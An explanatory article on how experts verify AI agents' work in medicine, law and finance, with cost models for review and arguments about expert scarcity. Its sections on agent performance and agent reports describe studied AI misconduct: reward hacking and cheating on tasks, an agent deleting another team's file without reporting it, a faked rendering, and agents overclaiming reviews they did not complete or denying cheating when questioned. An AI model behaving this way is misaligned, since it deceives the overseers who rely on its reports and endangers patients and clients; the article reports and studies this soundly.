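# Human expert verification of AI agents' work in medicine, law and finance

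## What it means for an expert to verify AI work

In expert verification, a qualified person checks whether work produced by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is correct and fit for use, either before anyone relies on it or soon afterwards. Medicine, law and finance depend on this check more than most fields do, because mistakes there can do lasting harm and because professional rules usually hold a named person responsible for the result. Much of the work now comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction along the way, often using tools such as databases or spreadsheets.

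When a patient asks to renew a prescription, an agent may open her record, check her laboratory results and other medicines, and prepare the renewal. A physician or another licensed prescriber ordinarily signs it, though a pilot in Utah has tested letting an AI system issue some renewals itself. In a law firm, an agent may draft a brief, the written argument a party submits to a court. The agent searches past decisions, picks the helpful ones and writes the argument around them. A lawyer on the case signs the brief. A bank may have an agent prepare a credit memo, which sets out the case for or against lending to a borrower. The agent takes figures from the borrower's accounts, calculates the ratios and recommends a decision. Practice varies, but typically a loan officer or analyst puts their name on the memo and a senior credit officer or a committee approves the loan.

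Sign-off is the act by which a named professional accepts responsibility for a piece of work. It carries professional accountability, which means the signer must answer for the work to a court, regulator, licensing body, client or patient, and faces penalties for failure. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) starts from a 2024 statement by the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The signer is often also the expert reviewer, the person with the training (and often the licence) to judge the work, but a junior lawyer may check the brief that a partner signs. A signature is poor evidence that anybody checked the work.

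### Checking an output, testing a system, supervising a process

People use "human oversight" for several activities that can succeed or fail separately. Suppose a bank runs a credit agent on 200 old loan files before adopting it, and finds 190 of the agent's memos sound. This test of the system helps the bank decide whether to use the agent, and for which kinds of loan, but it doesn't show whether the memo a loan officer is reading today is sound. Devine (2026) makes the same distinction for accounting firms in *Checking AI's Answers Isn't the Same as Testing It*, and argues that they need to build a test before they hand a task over.

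Supervising a process is different again, and someone can do it well without ever reading a memo. A supervisor decides which files the agent may open, sets the loan size above which it must pass the case to a human expert (known as escalation), and watches complaint and default rates over months.

Verification, in the narrow sense, means checking an individual output, such as a single memo. A bank with an excellent agent and careful supervision still relies on individual memos to make loans, and some of them will be wrong. An error that passes review and reaches use is an escaped error. Testing can show roughly how many errors to expect, and supervision can limit the damage they do, but only checking the output itself can stop a particular error from escaping.

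### Three levels of checking

Ashoo, a physician, divides checking an AI's medical answer into three steps. The reviewer checks first whether the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits the patient. He calls the first step straightforward and the second cumbersome, and he asks who has time for the third.

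A hypothetical patient shows why verification gets harder. A 71-year-old woman takes metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, and wants a three-month refill. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so the prescriber must check her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function. Her eGFR has fallen from 58 to 41 in six months. The agent recommends renewing the full dose because the drug's US label permits metformin down to an eGFR of 30.

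The label exists and contains a threshold of 30, which a clerk could confirm in a minute with a search.

The label rules out metformin at an eGFR below 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already taking it drops below 45, the label calls for the prescriber to weigh benefit against risk. The agent has turned this instruction to reassess into a permission. A pharmacist would probably catch the error, but the clerk would probably miss it because the number 30 is there on the page.

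Suppose the agent had read the label perfectly, weighed benefit against risk as told, and still recommended the full dose. Somebody should also explain why she had a fall of 17 points in half a year. She may have been dehydrated when the last blood sample was taken. She may also have a scan booked that uses injected contrast dye, in which case she should stop the drug around the time of the scan. A reviewer has to know enough medicine to think of these questions, because nothing in the passage the agent cited would prompt them. In this way, as Ashoo warns, a recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is legitimate and every statement is defensible.

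The same levels apply in law and finance. The fabricated citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court are failures at the first level, which is the easiest to check. At the second level, interpretation, a lawyer would ask whether a quoted sentence comes from the court's holding or from a dissent. At the last level, the lawyer would ask whether the argument helps this client before this judge, or gives away a point the client will need later. With a credit memo, anyone can compare the profit figure with the borrower's accounts. An accountant is needed to notice that the figure includes the one-off sale of a building, and a lender with some experience of the trade is needed to judge whether the business could repay if its largest customer left.

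A firm can divide the labour accordingly and give source-checking to junior staff or to software. But success at the first level may wrongly reassure people about the third. Tracing citations starts from what the agent wrote, so it can miss omissions, which account for many of the worst errors.

### Work a machine can check and work it cannot

Some work can be checked mechanically. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a proof checker, a program such as Lean, confirm that every step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, it hardly matters who or what wrote it, or how persuasively. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Bookkeeping has a weaker test. If total debits don't equal total credits, the ledger contains an error, but some errors leave the totals equal. For example, if an agent records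 the purchase of a delivery van as a repair, the books still balance but the year's profit is wrong.

Most of what a physician, lawyer or lender signs has no such test at the time of signing. Ground truth, the fact or outcome that settles whether the work was right, may arrive months later or never. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) observe that in fields like these, an answer is easy to produce but checking it often requires domain expertise. In one of their examples, an AI agent diagnoses a patient with acute diverticulitis, an inflammation in the wall of the colon. The patient's history fits the diagnosis, but the physical examination findings do not match the clinical guidelines on abdominal tenderness and fever, and the estimated probability that the agent is right drops to 0.5. Laboratory results raise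 it again, and a CT scan raises it further.

The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' rule, written in log odds. If *p*ₜ is the probability, after step *t*, that the diagnosis is correct, then

log [*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)] = log [*p*ₜ₋₁ / (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)] + *e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the step would be if the diagnosis were right, divided by how likely it would be if the diagnosis were wrong. Starting from 0.5, a scan result nine times likelier under a correct diagnosis lifts the probability to 0.9. In a formal proof one invalid step is fatal. A diagnosis can survive a finding that does not fit, and somebody has to say how much weight that finding deserves.

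Experts use their expertise to supply *e*ₜ. Zhang and colleagues could not compute it directly, so they had a language model rate each step and compared the ratings on 5,000 partial case histories. The ratings separated correct from incorrect diagnoses when the model used a relevant clinical guideline, but not to a statistically significant degree when it relied on its own general knowledge.

### How good agents are in late 2026

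*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a useful measure of how well agents do work that only people can judge. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's deliverable, which took a median of 11.5 hours to produce. Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

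Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, which are written lists of scoring criteria, but found them often insufficient because a deliverable could satisfy every listed item and still fall short of professional standards. They settled on a single overall judgement and report agreement between evaluators above 94%. Chance alone could produce agreement that high. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of verdicts.

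The scores have since risen steeply. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for the leading model. By November, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest model, reported 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So the best agent now matches or beats a paid professional on about two projects in five.

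That ratio can't be assumed to hold for prescriptions or briefs. The projects are concentrated in design, architecture, video and data analysis, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with people or waiting for results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are too self-contained to show that an agent could take over a whole profession. Renewing a prescription may be much easier than designing a bathroom, but a mistake can harm a patient.

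The index also shows that work can look good without being good. One project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer had to open the model file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, an AI model that assesses another AI's work, and set its passing threshold using earlier systems. The judge correctly ranked two newer models above the rest but greatly overstated their success rates. It put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%.

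Faking a render is a small case of what researchers call reward hacking, or cheating, in which the agent reaches something that counts as success by a route the user did not want. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an incident in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

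The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), and rates from Gray Swan's scenarios may not hold in a clinic or a bank. But the differences between models are too large to be due to chance. Even at a rate of 4%, an expert who reviews 50 pieces of work a week would see about two in which the agent took a forbidden shortcut.

### Why an agent's account of its work is not proof

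When an agent finishes, it usually writes a report saying that it has read all the files, run the checks and found no problems. The model generates this report in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing forces the report to match what happened. Ashoo makes the same point about explanations of medical advice, which may be plausible without being a record of how the model reached its conclusion. A busy reviewer will still be tempted to start with the report.

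*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, including a collection of mathematical proofs awaiting sign-off. The study compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. Even though reading a single line of a file counted as looking at it, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, either because it claimed a full review or because it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

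These were tests, and they predate the newest models, but everyday software work shows similar problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between programmers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database when its new routine was discarding every instruction it received. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. An agent can misreport good work or honestly report failed work, so a reviewer has to check the report and the work separately.

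Asking an agent about its work afterwards is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning the models wrote while working often didn't mention the cheating either.

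Better evidence comes from records that the agent does not write itself, such as the log its software keeps of every file opened and every command run. Smyth and colleagues relied on such records. Comparable measurements from medicine, law and finance are harder to find, but the method also applies there. For example, a log could show whether the agent renewing the metformin ever opened the patient's kidney results. The prescriber would still have to judge whether an eGFR of 41 should have stopped the renewal.

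## What checking costs and when it pays

A prescriber who opens the kidney results, notices the fall in eGFR and phones the patient may spend longer on the refill than if she had prepared it herself. Whether the agent has helped her depends on how long such checks take, how often the agent's work passes them, and how much harm a missed error would have done.

### Reviewing every draft

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models tasks based on real work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation then compared unlabeled deliverables from the models and a human professional. For 220 of the tasks, the researchers also estimated how much time a professional would save by having a model attempt the task first.

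Let *H* be the time the professional needs to do the task alone, *M* the time the model needs, *R* the time it takes to review the model's draft, and *w* the acceptance rate, meaning the chance that the draft is good enough to use. Suppose she tries the model once and does the whole task by hand if the draft fails. She always waits for the draft and reviews it, and she does the full task with probability 1 − *w*. Her expected time is

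*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

She could instead keep asking for new drafts until one passes. She reviews the first draft for certain, a second with probability 1 − *w*, a third with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on. If every draft has the same chance of passing, that series adds up to 1/*w* drafts, and her expected time is

(*M* + *R*)/*w*

*H* averaged 404 minutes, by the professionals' own estimates, and *R* averaged 109 minutes, measured by software that timed the graders. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft to the professional's 39% of the time. One try therefore takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12. Unlimited retries take 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. The model alone is about 90 times faster than the professional, but the need to review its drafts removes nearly all of that advantage.

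Both methods are faster than working alone only when *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 28% here. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a professional who tried it once would have worked at 0.87 times her normal speed, and one who kept retrying would have worked at 0.46 times her normal speed.

With a perfect model, *w* = 1 and both formulas reduce to *M* + *R*, so the speed-up can't exceed *H*/(*M* + *R*), or about 3.6. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) compares this ceiling to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. A model that worked instantly would raise the ceiling only to 3.7. For a larger speed-up, the professional would have to review faster or review less.

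The 39% acceptance rate is for a 2025 model. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), so the higher acceptance rates below are hypothetical. The times are for GPT-5.

| Acceptance rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 60% (hypothetical) | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 2.08 | 2.85 |
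| 95% (hypothetical) | 3.02 | 3.38 |
| 100% (ceiling) | 3.56 | 3.56 |

At 95%, review takes 109 of the 134 minutes of each try. Acceptance rates from the Remote Labor Index do not belong in this table because its projects are longer and of a different kind. Scores also depend heavily on how hard the work is. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on its benchmark, which includes finance and legal work.

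The formulas understate the model's benefit in some ways. A failed draft is rarely worthless. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and a professional would fix such a draft rather than start again. Lijo varies the effort of fixing a draft from none to a complete redo, and finds that the one-try speed-up could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56. The formulas also leave out the time a firm spends reviewing its human employees' work, which may be considerable for a junior's draft.

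Other simplifications favor the model. Win rates fell as tasks got longer, so the tasks that experts must redo are probably longer than average. The 109-minute review time comes from graders who were choosing the better of two or more deliverables, and a lawyer who must answer for every citation may need longer. The formulas also don't account for reviewers' mistakes, although pairs of experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classified roughly 3% of the GPT-5 failures they reviewed as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. In medicine or law, a few such errors could outweigh the time saved on hundreds of good drafts.

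### How long to look for an error

Lijo puts a price on escaped errors and asks how long a reviewer should look for them. He borrows from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it if it is there. If she checks for *V* minutes, her chance of finding it is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

With κ = 5, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so she finds fewer new errors in each extra minute.

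A found error takes *R*′ minutes to repair, and an escaped one costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later. Catching an error therefore saves *c* − *R*′ minutes. The first minute of checking catches one with a probability of about *q*/κ, so it is worth spending only if *q*(*c* − *R*′)/κ is greater than one. The threshold error rate is

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*′)

Below the threshold, the reviewer does better not to check at all. Above it, she should continue until another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens after

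*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, *R*′ is 10 and *c* is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold error rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. If an agent errs in 10% of drafts, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes per draft. If a new version errs in 2%, the best time falls to 4.3 minutes.

The new version saves the reviewer eight minutes a draft, but the finished work has as many errors as before. The old agent had an error rate of 10%, and she missed about 8.5% of the errors, which left 0.85%. The new agent's error rate is 2%, but she checks its work more briefly and misses about 42% of the errors, which again leaves 0.85%. As long as *q* stays above the threshold, a reviewer who minimises total cost will let errors through at the threshold rate, however good the agent is. Quality won't improve until the agent is so reliable that she stops checking.

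A firm can reduce escaped errors by making checking faster. If the agent attaches the exact passage behind each claim and κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold and the escape rate both halve, to 0.42%. A more accurate agent would not lower the escape rate until its error rate fell below the threshold.

### Medical and legal stakes

A loss of ten hours is plausible for a wrong figure in an internal report, but a harmful prescription or a brief that draws sanctions can do far more damage. The following table raises *c* and keeps Lijo's other numbers the same. The largest value, 1,000 hours, roughly represents a malpractice claim.

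| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold error rate | Checking time, agent wrong 10% of the time | Checking time, agent wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 12.3 min | 4.3 min |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 23.9 min | 15.9 min |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | 35.4 min | 27.4 min |

In the last row, checking is worthwhile unless the agent errs less than once in 12,000 drafts. An agent that errs once in 1,000 would still warrant about twelve minutes of checking. Because the formula contains a logarithm, a hundredfold rise in the stakes adds only 23 minutes. If errors are quick to find, review therefore becomes necessary at much lower stakes than those that would make it too expensive.

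There are obvious objections to measuring a patient's death in minutes. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer counts the whole loss from an error, whoever bears it, whereas a real reviewer may bear very little of it. If a missed drug interaction harms the patient but has no consequences for a hurried prescriber, the prescriber's own *c* is close to zero and she has little reason to look. Penalties can make up part of the difference. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. No doubt many do, but fabricated citations have kept turning up in court, so the threat of sanctions does not make every lawyer check.

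Lijo's results also rest on the strong assumptions that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that a repaired draft is sound. They also assume that the reviewer knows the agent's true error rate, never raises a false alarm, and decides in advance how long to read. When Lijo let the reviewer stop at the first error found, the escape rate was no longer constant. It was 0.60% for an agent wrong in 30% of drafts and 0.84% for one wrong in 2%, so slightly more errors got past the reviewer with the better agent. The logarithmic formula for checking time also fails under other detection curves.

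The value of κ depends on who is looking and for what, so the exponential curve's other implication, that anyone who looks for long enough finds the error, can fail in practice. This matters more for expert work. The clerk who confirmed that the metformin label contains the number 30 could read it all afternoon without wondering why the patient's kidneys had declined. For that error, κ is effectively infinite for the clerk but may be a minute for a kidney specialist. Paying for a better-qualified reviewer may therefore achieve more than paying a cheaper one for extra minutes.

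### When the reviewer misjudges the agent

If the reviewer believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is, then with κ = 5 she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft. But more errors escape, and once they are counted, the net loss is equivalent to 33.5 minutes a draft, as long as the agent's true error rate is more than ten times the threshold. If she instead believes the agent is ten times less reliable than it is, the net loss is only about 7 minutes a draft.

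Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, some of which he had altered. It could look up any figure, at a stated 3 minutes each, and its instructions said that a missed error would waste ten hours. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and he told the reviewer so, it looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the stated times, making fewer lookups saved an average of 21 minutes per draft but wasted 135 minutes through missed errors.

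The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, rather than following the smooth curve in the theory. It switched close to the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile. This may be because a program can follow the prices in its instructions more literally than a tired associate would. The experiment supports the idea that false confidence reduces checking, but it can't show how strongly people respond.

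A study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalysed, provides some evidence about people. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They saved an average of 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. The AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little at stake in an experiment.

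A firm can do the same division with its own figures if it measures errors as well as hours. Few lawyers know the error rate of the tool they are using. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who has no evidence about where her tool tends to fail on her task, so she must check everything or accept a significant risk. Her past experience may not help much, because a model's performance can shift even within a named version. To establish that the error rate is below her threshold, she would first have to audit a large number of drafts.

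### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that a gain in efficiency from AI brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He argues that generative models have no built-in connection to the facts and that users cannot see how the models reach an answer. Lawyers, however, owe the court honesty and must take responsibility for every line they submit.

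Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the paradox a hypothesis and supports it by arguing that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. He also cites a study in which AI tools built for law firms produced false information 17% to 33% of the time.

The cost of checking must be subtracted from the gain. The word "correspondingly" is contentious because it implies that this cost rises about as fast as the gain. That would be unusual in Lijo's model, where a better agent needs less checking and the amount of checking rises only slowly with the stakes.

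Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski illustrate the paradox in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. They imagine an AI system doing research that would take a lawyer ten hours and returning it with 25 citations. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which they suggest could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes a citation. By the one-try formula, a review that long saves time only if more than 80% of drafts pass. At five minutes a citation, the review would take about two hours and would save time if more than about 21% of drafts passed.

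Lijo's formula gives a similar result. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of its research memos, and a mistake does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of work. If the lawyer needs two hours on average to find an error, she should check for 7.8 hours, and the AI saves her very little time. If she needs five minutes, she should check for 35 minutes. These inputs are invented, but the results suggest that the paradox holds only for work in which errors are slow to find.

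Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), written by a practising lawyer, disputes Yuvaraj's whole argument. The lawyer argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts, and that AI only changes where in the process they do it. In the lawyer's view, editing a decent first draft is faster than writing from nothing, even including the time spent checking. Firms can also use AI for only some parts of a file, so a poor result in legal research is weak evidence about its value elsewhere. The lawyer adds that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers spend on these tasks and that his evidence on false citations is out of date.

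The first of these points exposes a flaw in Embry and Rogozinski's example. A lawyer who does the research by hand reads the cases as she finds them, so the ten hours already include some of the eight hours of checking. But AI also creates new checking. A reader with more than thirty years in practice replied to the Slaw article that it can take quite a while to establish that a case doesn't exist, which a lawyer working from textbooks and case indexes never has to do. The reader added that checking must also cover what the AI left out. On that view, the paradox holds in many situations but not all.

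Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal reaches a similar conclusion in Law Journal Newsletters (2026): verification takes little work for low-stakes tasks and a great deal for core legal work. That seems right, but the difficulty of checking doesn't depend only on the stakes. A chronology of a client's emails may be central to a case and still be easy to check, because each date links to a message. An argument that no court has yet considered is hard to check even if the client is suing for only a thousand dollars. Data is still missing on how long lawyers take to check AI drafts for each type of task.

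### Time spent checking

Finance has more figures, though not very good ones. The accounting software company Sage commissioned the research firm IDC to survey 2,275 senior finance decision-makers by telephone in February 2026. Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week "reconstructing, validating, and defending" AI outputs, with 48% spending 15 hours or more and 19% spending at least 30.

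These numbers are consistent only if the other 52% average less than about six hours, so the mean is far from what most respondents reported. A senior manager could hardly spend 30 hours a week checking AI and still do the job, and some respondents may have counted their whole team's time. "Defending" an output can also mean explaining it to the board, which is not verification in the narrow sense. In the same survey, 62% of organisations still ran their finance work manually or by fixed rules, which makes 13 hours of checking AI look high. Sage also sells software that it promotes as easy to verify. The survey is fair evidence that finance managers find checking burdensome, but it is weak evidence of how many hours they spend on it.

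Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* reports a smaller study that found a more modest change in the working week. Two researchers surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions at 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used generative AI moved about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week from routine data entry to other work, such as quality assurance and communicating with clients. Some of the freed time therefore went into checking, though the figure doesn't separate checking from the rest. Much of this work was bookkeeping, where a reviewer can compare an entry with a receipt, so κ is small.

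In medicine, Lijo cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians worked through patient cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case (confidence interval 17 to 221 seconds). They also scored higher on the quality of their reasoning, a benefit that a hospital would miss if it measured only time. The trial did not record how much of the extra time went into checking the model's suggestions.

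## Why expert reviewers are scarce and how the supply could shrink

Lijo's formulas give the time a reviewer should spend looking for an error, on the assumption that she already knows how to find it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask how many such reviewers the economy can support and who will replace them. They argue that once artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on the time of people who can check that work and take responsibility for it. They also expect automation to reduce the supply of those people just as demand for them rises. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not fit its equations to data.

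### The cost of verification

Catalini and colleagues write the cost of verifying a task as

c_H = *w*(*S*) × t_fb / *S*

*S* is the reviewer's experience, *w*(*S*) is what someone with that experience earns, and t_fb is the feedback delay, the time between a decision and the arrival of ground truth about it. The formula divides by experience because an experienced reviewer can often tell how a case will turn out without waiting for the result. It multiplies by delay because the price covers both the time spent reading and "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected", since the reviewer has to answer for the outcome throughout that time.

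A firm also has a verification budget, *B*, the most it will pay to check a task. It can afford the check if c_H is below *B*. It will give the task to an agent if the agent costs less than a person. Agents get cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, whereas human experience builds up slowly. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect agents' share of tasks to outgrow the share that people can affordably check, and they call the difference the measurability gap.

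Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can understate the problem. Suppose agents can cheaply do six tasks out of ten and people can afford to check five, but only three tasks are on both lists. The gap is one task in ten, yet agents can cheaply do three tasks that nobody can afford to check. They call such tasks the "runaway risk zone".

### One day against two years

Suppose an agent writes credit memos for two loans to the same borrower, for the same amount and with the same risk of default. One loan is due tomorrow and the other in two years. A loan officer who costs the bank $1,000 a day needs half an hour to read either memo. Her experience is 10 on an arbitrary scale.

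For the one-day loan, c_H is 1,000 × 1 / 10, or $100. For the two-year loan, it is 1,000 × 730 / 10, or $73,000. On a budget of $500 a memo, the bank can afford to verify only loans due in less than five days. To verify the two-year loan within that budget, the bank would need an officer with more than 146 times the experience at the same pay.

Banks approve two-year loans every day without spending $73,000 on reading a memo. The cost of standing behind the decision, which Catalini and colleagues could say the figure includes, need not rise in proportion to delay either, because waiting does not add errors to a memo after the officer signs it.

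Delay does add the cost of carrying the risk. Suppose the bank sets aside $10,000 against a mistake, at a cost of 8% a year. The reserve costs about $2 for one day and $1,600 for two years. Adding $62.50 for half an hour of the officer's time brings the cost of verification to about $65 for the short loan and $1,660 for the long one, a ratio of 26 rather than 730. With a reserve of $1,000, the ratio is only about 3.5. These inputs are invented, but any fixed cost of reading makes the ratio lower than 730.

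Some harm does grow with time, as when a patient takes the wrong dose every day until somebody notices. Other facts count against the formula. Legal time limits on claims can end the reviewer's exposure, and a borrower's quarterly accounts may reveal a bad loan long before it falls due. Catalini and colleagues allow for such early evidence by treating it as a shorter delay. But their formula gives a cost of zero when the outcome is known immediately, although a lawyer would still have to read the brief. Delay is better treated as one part of the cost of review. It also makes learning harder, because reviewers who hear late about their mistakes have less chance to correct their habits.

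Catalini and colleagues suggest that reviewers' pay may rise faster than their experience, for example in proportion to *S*^1.5. Doubling a reviewer's experience would then multiply her pay by 2.8 and the cost of each check, c_H, by 1.4. This helps explain why a firm might give up on expert review of its hardest work. Elsewhere, they hold pay fixed and conclude that a less experienced workforce makes verification more expensive, but it would make verification cheaper if pay rose with *S*^1.5. Both claims could hold if a shortage of experts raised the pay of those who remained, a possibility they mention but do not work out.

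Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop", with much of the economics there for show. Clark also thought parts of it read like AI-generated text. Catalini and colleagues thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and write that they supplied the "intent and verification" themselves. The inconsistency over pay gives Clark's doubt some support. The paper's claims about training are easier to defend and depend less on the exact equations.

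### Where experts would go

In the model, a firm sets its verification budget by weighing that spending against the losses it would bear from unchecked work, so higher liability leads to a larger budget. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to concentrate in fields such as health care, financial services and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm itself. Where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak, they expect firms to use agents without expert review and leave other people to bear the losses.

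They also expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few large firms with enough capital to guarantee agents' work. Everyone else would get output without a guarantee. Even the large firms would have to check only a sample of the work, because they can add agents much faster than they can train reviewers.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that experts could not verify agents' work in fields where outcomes take too long to appear. They name corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital, where an agent could produce impressive quarterly figures for years before anyone learned that its plan was bad. But companies and investors already pay experienced people a great deal to judge strategies and investments, and they seem willing to do so long before they can find out whether those judgments were right.

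*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, by the independent researcher Wenjun Cao, reaches a similar prediction by a different route. Cao compares work that draws on years of human learning with cheap AI output that looks the same. Let *g*, between 0 and 1, be how reliably an inspection can tell them apart, Δ*q* the difference in their value, and *c*ᵥ the cost of inspecting. Inspection pays roughly when

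*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*ᵥ

If the difference is worth $400 and an inspection costs $150, inspecting is worthwhile only if *g* is at least 0.375. As AI output becomes more polished, *g* falls, and below that level evaluators stop inspecting. They then pay the same for both kinds of work, and people who spent years learning can't compete on price. Cao sorts fields into four stages of this decline.

| Stage | Field | State of checking |
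|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical medicine | Clinicians still review AI-written notes and summaries because mistakes can hurt patients |
| 2 | Law | Lawyers check because courts punish false filings |
| 3 | Academic publishing, software security reports | Submissions arrive faster than reviewers can check them |
| 4 | Content platforms | Platforms reward attention, however the creator made the work |

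Evidence for the third stage comes from machine learning and open-source software. An examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, found invented citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had already read each of those papers without noticing. At cURL, an open-source project that makes software for transferring data, about 20% of the security reports submitted in 2025 were AI-generated. The share of all security reports that described a real flaw fell to roughly 5%, and the maintainer considered ending the rewards for finding flaws.

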